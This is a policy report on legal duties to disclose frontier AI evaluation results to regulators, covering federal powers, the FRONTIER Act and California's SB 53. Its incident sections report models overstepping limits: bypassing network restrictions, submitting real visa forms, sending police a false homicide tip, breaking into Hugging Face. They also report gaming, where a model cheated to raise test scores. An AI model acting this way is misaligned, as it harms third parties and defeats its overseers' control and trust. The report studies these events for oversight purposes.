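# Compelled Disclosure of Frontier AI Evaluation Results to Regulators

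## What is an evaluation result, and what does it mean to compel one?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test them for dangerous abilities and keep most of the findings to themselves. An evaluation result is any information from one of these tests, from a single score to the full record. Compelled disclosure is a legal duty, backed by a penalty, to give information to a regulator, an auditor or the public. California and the European Union already impose such duties on frontier developers, and New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Kodama and Chen, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, 2026). How much a government learns depends on what the law counts as a result, who receives it, and when.

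### What developers test, and when

Some tests measure what a model could do for someone who wants to cause harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 covers whether the model could help people with an undergraduate science degree make a known chemical or biological weapon, and how well it finds and exploits software flaws. Other tests look at how a model behaves when nobody has asked for harm. For instance, monitoring during use by Anthropic's own staff caught Opus 5 occasionally trying to get around network restrictions to finish a task. Testers also attack a model's safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop it from helping the wrong person, by writing prompts to trick it into answering.

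Testing starts well before a release. Anthropic saves copies of a model at several points in training, tests some of them, and bases its final judgement on the version it plans to release and the trend leading up to it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes behavioural tests that a model must pass before the company's staff may use it widely. Testing continues after release, and much of it stays inside the companies, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

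The developer therefore starts out knowing much more about its model than outsiders do. Anthropic ran most of the Opus 5 tests itself. It also has things that no customer can buy, such as a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no safeguards and so gives an idea of what the model could do if someone broke through them. An outsider can test the product on sale and read what the company publishes. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding. They expect non-public information to matter more over time, partly because a company may use its most dangerous systems only in-house, and partly because it has good reason not to publish details that would help people defeat its safeguards. Governments do have some access.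 The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, ran cyber-attack and behaviour tests on Opus 5, but as one of the outside testers Anthropic chose to work with.

### The layers of a result

A law that orders a company to hand over its "results" leaves much unspecified. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked, required developers to provide "information, reports, or records". Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues noted in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) that the order did not specify precisely what those reports had to contain.

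In a hypothetical example, a developer gives a new model 40 cyber-attack tasks in a simulated network, with one attempt at each. The model completes 12 tasks with its safeguards off and 3 with them on. The developer then has six layers of information it could disclose.

| Layer | What it contains in the invented example |
|---|---|
| Score | 12 of 40 (30%) without safeguards; 3 of 40 (7.5%) with them |
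| Method | How the developer chose the tasks, which version of the model it tested, which tools and how much time the model had, what counted as completion, how skilled humans did |
| Raw transcripts | Everything the model wrote and every command it ran, in all 80 attempts |
| Judgement of risk | The developer's conclusion, say that the model would speed up a skilled attacker but would not make one out of a novice, with its reasons |
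| Planned safeguards | The filters and monitoring that the developer will use at release, and which customers will get a less restricted version |
| Access to the model | A secure connection through which an outsider can run these tasks, or different ones, with the safeguards on or off |

The score alone supports only limited conclusions. If the 40 tasks are treated as a random sample of the attacks that matter, the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) runs from about 18% to 45% without safeguards and from about 3% to 20% with them. If the developer reported only the score with safeguards, "3 of 40", the report would be true but badly misleading. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) describe how this kind of selective reporting makes a model look less dangerous than it may prove once users get past its safeguards. A pair of scores can also distinguish inability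 from refusal. When Anthropic tested whether Opus 5 could run a political influence campaign on its own, the finished model refused, which alone would not show what it could have done. The helpful-only version tried and fell well short.

A score can be close to meaningless without details of the method that produced it. McCaslin and colleagues wrote a reporting standard with 28 criteria for tests of chemical and biological abilities, and they think it would be fairly straightforward to extend to cyber tests. The criteria include the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs, a human comparison, the score that would have ruled the dangerous ability in or out, and whether the developer set that threshold beforehand. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reported a finding by the security company Gray Swan that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra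 cheated to raise its score at a rate of 0.8% across 25 test scenarios. Cheating once in 25 single runs would be 4%, so the 0.8% must come from repeated runs or finer grading, and a reader needs the method to know which.

The number of attempts matters especially for safeguards. Suppose the 3 tasks in the invented example are among the 12, so the safeguards stopped 9 of 12 attacks, or 75%. If every new attempt faced the same odds independently, an attacker with ten tries would get through at least once with probability 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%. Real attempts are not independent, and a company can ban a user who keeps trying. Still, "3 of 40 on one attempt" and "3 of 40 after ten attempts" describe very different safeguards. In some of its own tests, OpenAI reports results for a given number of attacks and counts the model as successful only if every attack fails.

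With the transcripts, a reader could go through the 28 tasks that the unguarded model failed and see whether it did not know where to begin, went wrong at the last step, or ran into a broken tool. Faults in the test itself do occur. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the test.

The developer's judgement cannot be calculated from the scores alone. Claude Opus 5 did about as well as another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, on automated tests of chemical and biological ability, and slightly better on some. Anthropic still concluded from further evidence that Mythos 5 is the stronger model in this field and that Opus 5 does not cross the company's threshold for help with novel weapons. That may well be right, but a regulator who had the scores without the reasoning could not tell. A judgement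 is also an opinion, and a plan for safeguards is a statement of intent, whereas a score records something that happened. This difference matters under the US First Amendment.

Access to the model, unlike a document, lets whoever has it produce results that the developer never obtained or never wanted. The EU's code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, recommends that evaluators get at least twenty business days with a model before release. According to Kodama and Chen, that access may extend to the model's internal workings and to versions with minimal safeguards, as far as security allows.

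### Who receives it

A regulator that receives the file in confidence can have all six layers without helping attackers, provided it keeps them secure. Its specialists could study the 12 attacks that worked, warn the operators of similar networks, ask for further tests, or compare the file with those of other developers. Kolt and colleagues write that a public body doing this work needs secure handling of information, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. They concede that governments would have to build much of that capacity, which will take time and talent.

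Brundage and colleagues advocate independent audits in which the auditor would rerun some of the tasks, check that the version tested was the version released, interview staff, and then publish a conclusion that outsiders could rely on without seeing the evidence. They want company boards, executives and in some cases regulators to get the full report, and everyone else to get a summary or a redacted version. Today, they say, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on non-public material. A legal duty could change that, and it could also make auditors report to government. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill under which outside evaluators would have 72 hours to notify the US Commerce Department of an imminent risk.

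The public can safely see less of the result. Customers could use the two scores and the judgement when deciding whether to buy, and researchers could criticise the method, but the transcripts of the 12 successful attacks would show readers how to repeat them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the developer leaves the sensitive details out of its public report, gives them to an independent body such as an AI security institute, and prints that body's statement about them. Kolt and colleagues would also share information with other developers that contribute reports of their own, but would give details of how a company trains its models only to government.

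### What sets off the duty

A report submitted before release reaches the regulator while the release decision is still open. If the regulator thinks 3 of 40 is too many, the developer can still tighten its filters. Periodic reports can also cover models that a company uses internally and releases much later or never. California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. The same law requires developers to report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days, and to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Regulators can also ask for information themselves. In guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote, the European Commission warns companies that stay outside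 the code of practice that they may face more requests for information and for access to their models. Laws also limit who has to report, often based on the computing power used in training.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) compares reporting on fixed dates with reporting at each important change. Fixed dates are easier to enforce. Reporting at each change would be more informative, but it relies on the developer to notice the change and disclose it. The paper proposes combining the two, with a report due every 90 days or whenever the company's use of its internal models changes significantly, whichever comes sooner. It leaves the definition of "significantly" to later work, which matters because a developer who would rather not report has every reason to read the word narrowly.

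### The case for reporting, and its costs

Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, give three reasons for reporting. First, it makes developers, officials and outside experts aware of risks by informing them of how models fail and what new abilities they have. Second, it should give companies an incentive to behave more safely. A developer who expects outsiders to check its claims has reason to test carefully, and its less cautious rivals come under pressure to do the same. Third, officials need information about a technology to choose sensible aims and write rules for it. If a developer reported a new cyber ability, for example, national security experts could propose more tests or other measures. These reasons are plausible, but Kolt and colleagues support them mostly by analogy with aviation, finance and health care, and do not measure how much reporting changes what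 developers do.

Disclosure creates risks and costs money. A leaked file describing an unreleased model or how a company trained it would be valuable to competitors. Dangerous details could help an attacker if they were published, or if someone stole a confidential report from the office that received it. In the invented example, the developer already has the score and can hand it over for free, but someone would have to go through 80 transcripts to remove trade secrets and working attacks, and outside access to an unguarded model requires engineers and a secure place to work. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of reporting on internal models to come from the initial set-up, with later reports comparatively cheap for companies that already write system cards, though they did not study the costs in detail. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to cost more the more assurance they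 provide.

Kolt and colleagues themselves raise a more awkward objection, which is that a duty to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. The developer in the example could avoid reporting "12 of 40" by never running the tasks with the safeguards off. A law that covers only existing results would not prevent this. It would also have to require the test, and even then the results might be unreliable.

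Companies already do some reporting voluntarily. But Kolt and colleagues note that a developer may hold back unless it has some assurance that its competitors will take the same business risks. Brundage and colleagues see a similar problem with audits, where the companies that take part bear costs that the others avoid. If reporting is worthwhile, this seems to be the best general argument for requiring it rather than inviting it.

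### Receiving, compelling and obtaining

Three powers are easy to confuse here, because each can end with an evaluation result on an official's desk.

A government needs no power over a company to receive what the company volunteers. The White House took this approach in August 2026 with a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). But a company can stop volunteering, and others can pressure it to stop. In September, the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK AI Security Institute tested them (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026).

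To compel a company to disclose information, a government needs a law that covers that information and a penalty for refusal. California's law has both for the documents and incident reports it lists, with fines of up to one million dollars per violation for large developers. This does not mean the state can demand anything else in a developer's files, such as the transcripts.

Journalists, legislative committees and other agencies can seek information a government already holds by asking that government instead of the company, and a different body of law governs their requests. The UK institute, for example, has its own findings about Claude Opus 5, and anyone who wants its records has to ask the institute. This power can obtain only what the government has already learned through the other two. If the developer in the invented example told the government only "3 of 40", a request for the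 government's records would produce that figure but not the 12.

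## Can the US federal government make a developer hand over its results?

As of early December 2026, no federal law written for frontier AI requires developers to give the government their evaluation results. The government collected some results between January 2024 and January 2025 under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute. Since then it has relied on agreements with developers, public pressure, and investigative powers that Congress created for other purposes. A bill now in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create a standing duty to report.

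### The reporting duty of 2023

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, the most capable general models. Until the department set its own technical threshold, the order covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) describes three groups of required information. The first was how a company trained a model and protected the training. The second was who held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are needed to run the model) and how the company protected them. The third was how the model did in red-teaming, where testers attack a model to expose harmful abilities or weak safeguards.

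Until federal guidance on red-teaming was ready, the last group covered the results of any tests the company had run on certain dangers, including biological weapons, software flaws and a model's ability to copy itself. The developer in the previous section's invented example would have had to report its model's results on the 40 cyber-attack tasks only if it had run them.

The Commerce Department was collecting information by January 29, 2024, according to its own social media posts, which Bullock and colleagues cite. Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, described a survey in which companies shared their safety data every time they trained a new large language model. By July 2024 the department had published neither a rule nor any details of what it asked for. In September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required companies to report every quarter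 on training runs above the threshold, including those planned for the next six months, and then answer the bureau's questions.

The bureau never finished the rule because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. He could end the duty on his own because a president had created it. The revocation did not change the underlying statute, so a later president could try to use it again.

### Does the Defense Production Act reach test results?

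Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when he considers it necessary or appropriate for enforcing or administering the Act. Presidents have delegated this power to the Commerce Department. A person who willfully withholds information that section 705 requires commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

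The dispute is over what counts as administering the Act. Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbying groups objected to the 2023 order, arguing that the Act is about production, not restriction, and that AI is not a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues consider both arguments legally dubious. A duty to report does not by itself restrict what a company builds. Congress has also widened the Act's definition of national defense several times, and it now includes homeland security and critical infrastructure protection. A model that can break into a power company's network plausibly falls within that definition.

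A better objection is that the Bureau of Industry and Security has mostly used the section to survey whether an industry can supply what the country's defence needs. In 2022, for instance, it completed a study of supply chains in information and communications technology. It last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. Asking a whole industry about its capacity is rather different from asking a handful of companies for safety results on every new model.

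In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) use this history to argue against using the Act more widely. Section 705 is in Title VII, which they describe as a collection of provisions that help the government administer the rest of the Act. They read the power to gather information as a way to find weak points in supply chains that matter in a war or similar emergency. They conclude that compelled disclosure of a model to the government does not fit neatly into any part of the Act.

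The two papers address slightly different demands, though. Ball and Frazier discussed a proposed review system that would give officials access to a model before its release. The 2023 order asked for "information, reports, or records", wording that Bullock and colleagues point out mirrors section 705. A demand for scores and transcripts that a company already has therefore looks easier to defend than a demand for the model itself. A government lawyer could argue that the section also covers inspection of a company's property and that a model is property, but that would stretch a power the government has mostly used for surveys.

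Nobody had challenged the 2023 duty in court by July 2024, and the revocation ended it before a court could rule on it. The Act is also temporary. Its 2019 renewal ran to September 2025, although Ball and Frazier still discussed the Act in May 2026 as a law the president might try to use. To revive the reporting duty, a president would need the Act to be in force and would probably face a lawsuit.

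### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release. Such agreements let government testers examine a model directly rather than rely only on the developer's account of it.

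CAISI cannot require developers to provide any of this. A federal agency needs statutory authority to issue an administrative subpoena, a demand for documents or testimony that a court can enforce, and no statute gives CAISI that power. Congress has never formally authorised the centre, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. If a developer lets its agreement lapse, or supplies only the version with safeguards on, CAISI can object but cannot fine it.

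On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers for voluntary access to their models for up to 30 days before release. Ball and Frazier had proposed something similar a month earlier, with a testing period of two or three weeks. They expected companies to agree out of self-interest. A company would look reckless if it skipped the tests and criminals then used its model in a wave of attacks, and a working voluntary system might keep Congress or the White House from imposing a compulsory one. They also thought the results would be useful immediately. If CAISI found that a model could threaten critical infrastructure, it could tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which might then be able to fund help for the organisations most at risk. CISA would have to protect what it learned, or companies would conclude that cooperating leads to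 leaks.

A developer that declines the June request breaks no legal rule, but it may still feel pressure to comply. Also in 2026, the federal government issued an export-control order that took Anthropic models offline. Export controls make companies get a licence before they send certain products abroad, and Bullock and colleagues note that they cover software and data as well as physical goods. A company that has seen the government shut off a competitor's models, or its own, may hesitate to refuse a request for access, even though export controls are not a way of collecting test results. That is a reason to doubt that the arrangement is voluntary in practice, though one order does not show that officials would punish a company for keeping its results to itself.

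The government also has leverage as a customer. Bullock and colleagues think it reasonably likely that officials will attach conditions to federal contracts to oversee frontier AI. An agency that buys access to a model could ask for the "12 of 40" result as part of the deal. A developer could refuse and lose the sale, which might hurt a company with large government contracts but matter very little to one without them.

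### The visa forms and the "not optional" statement

In October 2026 the White House began to describe incident reporting as a duty, in response to incidents that Anthropic had found in its own testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts the best-known one. Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found and submitted the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August, according to the State Department official cited in UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The department did not process any of them, and its systems were not compromised. In another test, in July, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

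Anthropic itself reported the visa forms to the government. The Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials that President Trump had set up on October 4 to coordinate AI policy, responded. (The administration now calls AI "super intelligence.") RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* reported that the Force called notifying the government and repairing the harm "not optional" and a critical national security duty. Its leaders also warned that they would not tolerate late notification or weak corrective action, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

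The Force did not point to a statute that requires the reports or name a penalty for withholding them, so this falls short of compelled disclosure. UA.News adds that it did not explain how anyone would check whether companies comply. A White House task force cannot create a legal duty for private companies by announcing one. The Force's chair, Jay Clayton, who is also the Director of National Intelligence, seemed to accept that there was more to do. On October 17 he cited the visa forms as an example of why the Force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The Force would have had little reason to consider this if companies were already legally required to report.

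The Force held its first formal meeting on October 15. Stan reports that it did not discuss new laws or rules. It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. A day later, three federal bodies, including CISA and the National Security Agency, published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) describes all ten as voluntary. They cover a new category, the "control incident", in which a model takes significant actions nobody instructed and so gets around its operator's limits. The visa forms fit this description well. The practices also cover near-misses and give companies a channel for reporting both.

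The Force has 120 days to send the president its recommendations, which may include a proper reporting duty. The deadline is February 1, 2027 if counted from October 4, or February 12 if counted, as Stan does, from the adoption of the Force's charter on October 15.

In the meantime, companies have reasons both to report incidents and to withhold them. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report shows what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short, information as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer. The October statement adds pressure to report but offers no protection to companies that do.

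A reporting deadline would also not make a developer detect incidents sooner. Anthropic detected the false homicide tip in late September, about two months after its model had sent it, and the Philadelphia police heard about it in early October. Even a rule that required a report within three days of discovery would have shortened only the delay after detection. To detect the tip sooner, the company would have had to watch its tests more closely.

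### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, already has two main ways to make developers hand over some evaluation results.

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order companies to file special reports about their business, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025, the FTC used this power to ask seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, how they test and monitor the effects of their chatbots on children. Such an order can require a company to write something new, such as an explanation of its testing methods. If the company does not file, the FTC can ask a court to compel it to do so, and a daily fine starts 30 days after the agency gives notice of the default.

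The second way is a civil investigative demand, which the FTC can use to require documents, written answers and testimony when it is looking into a possible violation. Suppose the developer in the invented example advertised that its safeguards stop cyber-attacks. The FTC could investigate whether the claim was deceptive and demand both scores, the method and the transcripts. If the company refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and the company can argue there that it is too broad or falls outside the agency's authority. If the company loses and still refuses, it risks being held in contempt.

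In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide probe of frontier developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. Such a probe could reveal more than any of the voluntary arrangements. But the FTC's authority comes from laws on competition and on unfair and deceptive practices, which suit a misleading safety claim better than a dangerous capability that a company has neither disclosed nor released. Bullock and colleagues thought the FTC might use its powers to monitor frontier AI but was unlikely to use them for licensing.

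### Congress

A congressional committee can subpoena documents and witnesses on any subject where Congress might legislate, which clearly includes AI safety. It could ask for the full record of the 40 tasks, or for staff emails about them. If a company refuses, the committee can seek to have it held in contempt of Congress. Contempt is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. Congress can also ask a court to order compliance, though this tends to be slow. The Constitution limits both congressional and agency subpoenas.

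Many congressional inquiries never lead to a subpoena. In September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened a probe of OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. When a senator writes to a company with questions, the company can decline to answer and risk only bad publicity. The committee has the power to compel an answer, and in practice the party that runs the committee controls that power.

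Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 259 of the 435 in the House, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They will chair the committees from January, so Hawley will need their help to issue a subpoena. They may well give it, since Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups want the new Congress to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and Senator Ed Markey has promised a great many subpoenas. A new cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House also plans to look into the causes of AI incidents. As an informal group, it cannot issue subpoenas, so it will use its members' contacts in industry and government.

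Both the FTC and Congress have to know what to ask for. An investigator who doesn't know about the test with the safeguards off may ask only about the product on sale, and receive the truthful answer "3 of 40". Investigations also tend to begin after something has gone wrong. A standing duty to disclose would give regulators results even when no one suspects a problem.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

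The FRONTIER Act would create such a duty, with most reports going to a new Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department. Like the 2023 order, it uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, and it counts any later fine-tuning toward that total. A company that has trained a model above the threshold, or started to, is a "frontier developer". It is "large" if over the previous three years it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, and "very large" if it took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Each tier has all the duties of the tiers below it, plus additional ones.

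| Duty | Who owes it | What the developer discloses | Who receives it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Every frontier developer | Its assessments of catastrophic risk for the model, and their results | The public, at or before release; Commerce gets a copy without redactions |
| Incident report | Every frontier developer | What happened, and why it counts as a critical safety incident | Commerce, within 72 hours; a law enforcement agency, within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
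| Internal-use summary | Large developers | A summary of the catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models | Commerce, in confidence, every three months or on another agreed schedule |
| Compliance audit | Large developers | An outside auditor's report on whether the company follows its own safety framework | The public, Commerce and the Attorney General, with redactions, every year |
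| Independent assessment | Very large developers | A licensed assessor's view of whether the company has reduced its risks enough | Commerce, at least every six months; the public, with redactions |

The transparency report comes closest to a direct demand for evaluation results. It must include information about the result of each catastrophic risk assessment the company carried out under its safety framework. The bill does not define "results", so a score and a short conclusion might be enough, and nothing in this part calls for transcripts. A separate clause forbids a developer to knowingly give a false impression of anything the report must cover, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. A company that published "3 of 40" and concealed the "12 of 40" would have trouble defending itself under this clause.

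Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report, but only large ones have to write the safety framework under which the assessments take place. A company below the financial thresholds could therefore train a very capable model, adopt no framework, and publish a report with no assessments in it.

Developers could redact parts of the public version to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They would have to explain each redaction, keep the redacted passages for five years and send the Under Secretary a full copy. The text is less clear about the annual compliance audit. One clause gives officials a redacted report, but the general rule on redactions would entitle the Under Secretary to the full version.

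The independent assessment would give the most access to a company's files. The assessor, which would need a federal licence, could see unredacted records, interview staff and examine the company's systems. The developer could set reasonable security rules, but the assessor's report would have to mention any serious limit on access. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could then ask for the unredacted report and the material behind it, including the 80 transcripts if the assessor had relied on them. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an earlier finding. The bill exempts the assessment material from the federal law on public access to government records.

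In one respect, the bill would give officials less than they now ask for. Under the June 2026 order, they seek access before a model's release, whereas the bill's transparency report can arrive on release day. The internal-use summaries and the assessments might reveal a dangerous ability earlier, but they are due on a set schedule, so a company could finish testing a model and release it before the next ones are due.

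The incident reports would not cover everything the White House complained about in October. The definition of a critical safety incident includes stolen model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, "loss of control" of a model, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The visa forms caused far less harm than the 50 deaths or injuries, or billion dollars of damage, that the bill counts as catastrophic. Anthropic would have had to report them only if a model that strays onto a live website counts as "loss of control", a term the bill does not define.

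The Attorney General would be able to sue a company that refused to report for up to $1 million per violation. Each day would count as a new violation, so a report 30 days late could cost up to $30 million. That is 0.6% of three years' revenue for a company that only just counts as very large. A court could also order the company to comply, which may worry it more than the penalty.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce act on the reports. If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a renewable final order 90 days. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful ones could lead to prison. In exchange, other federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. The government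 could no longer use an export-control order to take a model offline for that reason.

### Would it displace state law?

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws. The July text would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The first area expressly includes the results, methods and thresholds of tests for catastrophic risk. States would keep their general laws, their rules for companies that merely use AI, and their laws to protect children.

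California could argue that its existing duties are not "new", but the sponsors seem to have intended the bill to cover existing duties too. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who helped write the bill, expected it to federalise the three states' laws. In return, state attorneys general could sign up to receive the incident reports and independent assessments, and could sue developers under the federal law.

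The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no time limit, so its restrictions on the states would stay until Congress changed them. There is some confusion about this, because Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that a Utah lawmaker criticised a three-year provision in the bill. Saxena describes a three-year limit in the Great American AI Act, a much longer draft that Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released in June.

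Trahan has since moved away from this approach. On November 19 she published an outline of a revised bill that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Someone would then have to decide which law is more protective. That is easy when the two differ only in their deadlines, as with California's 15 days for most critical safety incidents and the July text's 72 hours. It would be much harder if a state required fuller reports but allowed more time to file them.

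The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court, and in July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a policy statement that treats some of them as overridden by federal law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has this authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). If the administration succeeded against a state reporting law, developers would no longer have to report to that state, and no federal duty would replace the lost one.

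### Where the bill stands

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, and it went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. Saxena reports that in September he hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. On December 2, Keith still described states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, must be reintroduced.

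A new version would probably require more of developers. Trahan's outline would let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that it would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures about AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by December 1, and Trahan may go ahead without him. She had not yet released the full text.

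Other proposals differ mainly in how much they would leave to the developer. The June draft would have written CAISI into law and given it $100 million a year, but CAISI's standards would have stayed voluntary. Anthropic's draft bill relies on outside evaluators. The National AI Charter Act, proposed by Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, is much stricter. AI companies would need a federal charter, renewed every ten years, and high-risk systems would undergo testing in isolated government facilities before release. Officials would then produce their own results and depend far less on the developer's.

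It may be hard to get enough votes for a compulsory law. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get them. With 56 Democrats, that would take four Republicans. But he thinks President Trump, who opposes binding AI rules, could veto a strong bill. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, or 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives if every Democrat votes in favour. Wiblin thinks narrower measures have better prospects, and that a duty to report incidents to Congress might attract enough support from both parties. Congress would then learn about failures like the visa forms, but that duty alone would not give anyone the results of tests in which nothing went wrong.

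## What must developers report under the California, New York and Illinois laws?

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to publish summaries of how they assessed a model's risks and to notify the state of certain serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, came first, and the other two laws are based heavily on it. SB 53 requires a summary of test results, but not raw transcripts or access to a model.

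### Where SB 53 came from

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, that bill would have required annual outside audits, incident reports within 72 hours and a way to shut a model down completely. Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing, and the state convened experts to advise on those rules.

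The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), based its principles on "trust but verify". Under this approach, the state should let developers decide how to manage the risks, because they know their models best, but make them disclose enough for others to check. Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy* explains that disclosure might include the results of a company's own red-teaming and any evidence of misuse. The state could also keep a public register of AI incidents, as regulators do in aviation and pharmaceuticals.

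*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and a team led by Scott Singer, describes the dilemma behind this approach. If a state regulates a fast-changing technology too early, it may lock in rules that don't work, but if it waits, it may leave people exposed to serious harm. Compulsory disclosure gives lawmakers evidence for better rules later.

SB 53 cites the experts' report in its opening findings, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) confirms that the law adopted key elements of the report. But it adopted more of the report's approach to trusting developers than of its approach to verifying their claims. SB 53 does not require audits, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that it also dropped SB 1047's requirements to disclose testing.

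### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

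| Document | Who owes it | What it contains about evaluation results | Who receives it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers | How the company sets danger thresholds, tests for them and acts on the results, but no results | The public; the company reviews it at least once a year |
| Transparency report | Every frontier developer, but only large ones must cover risk | Summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | The public, at or before release |
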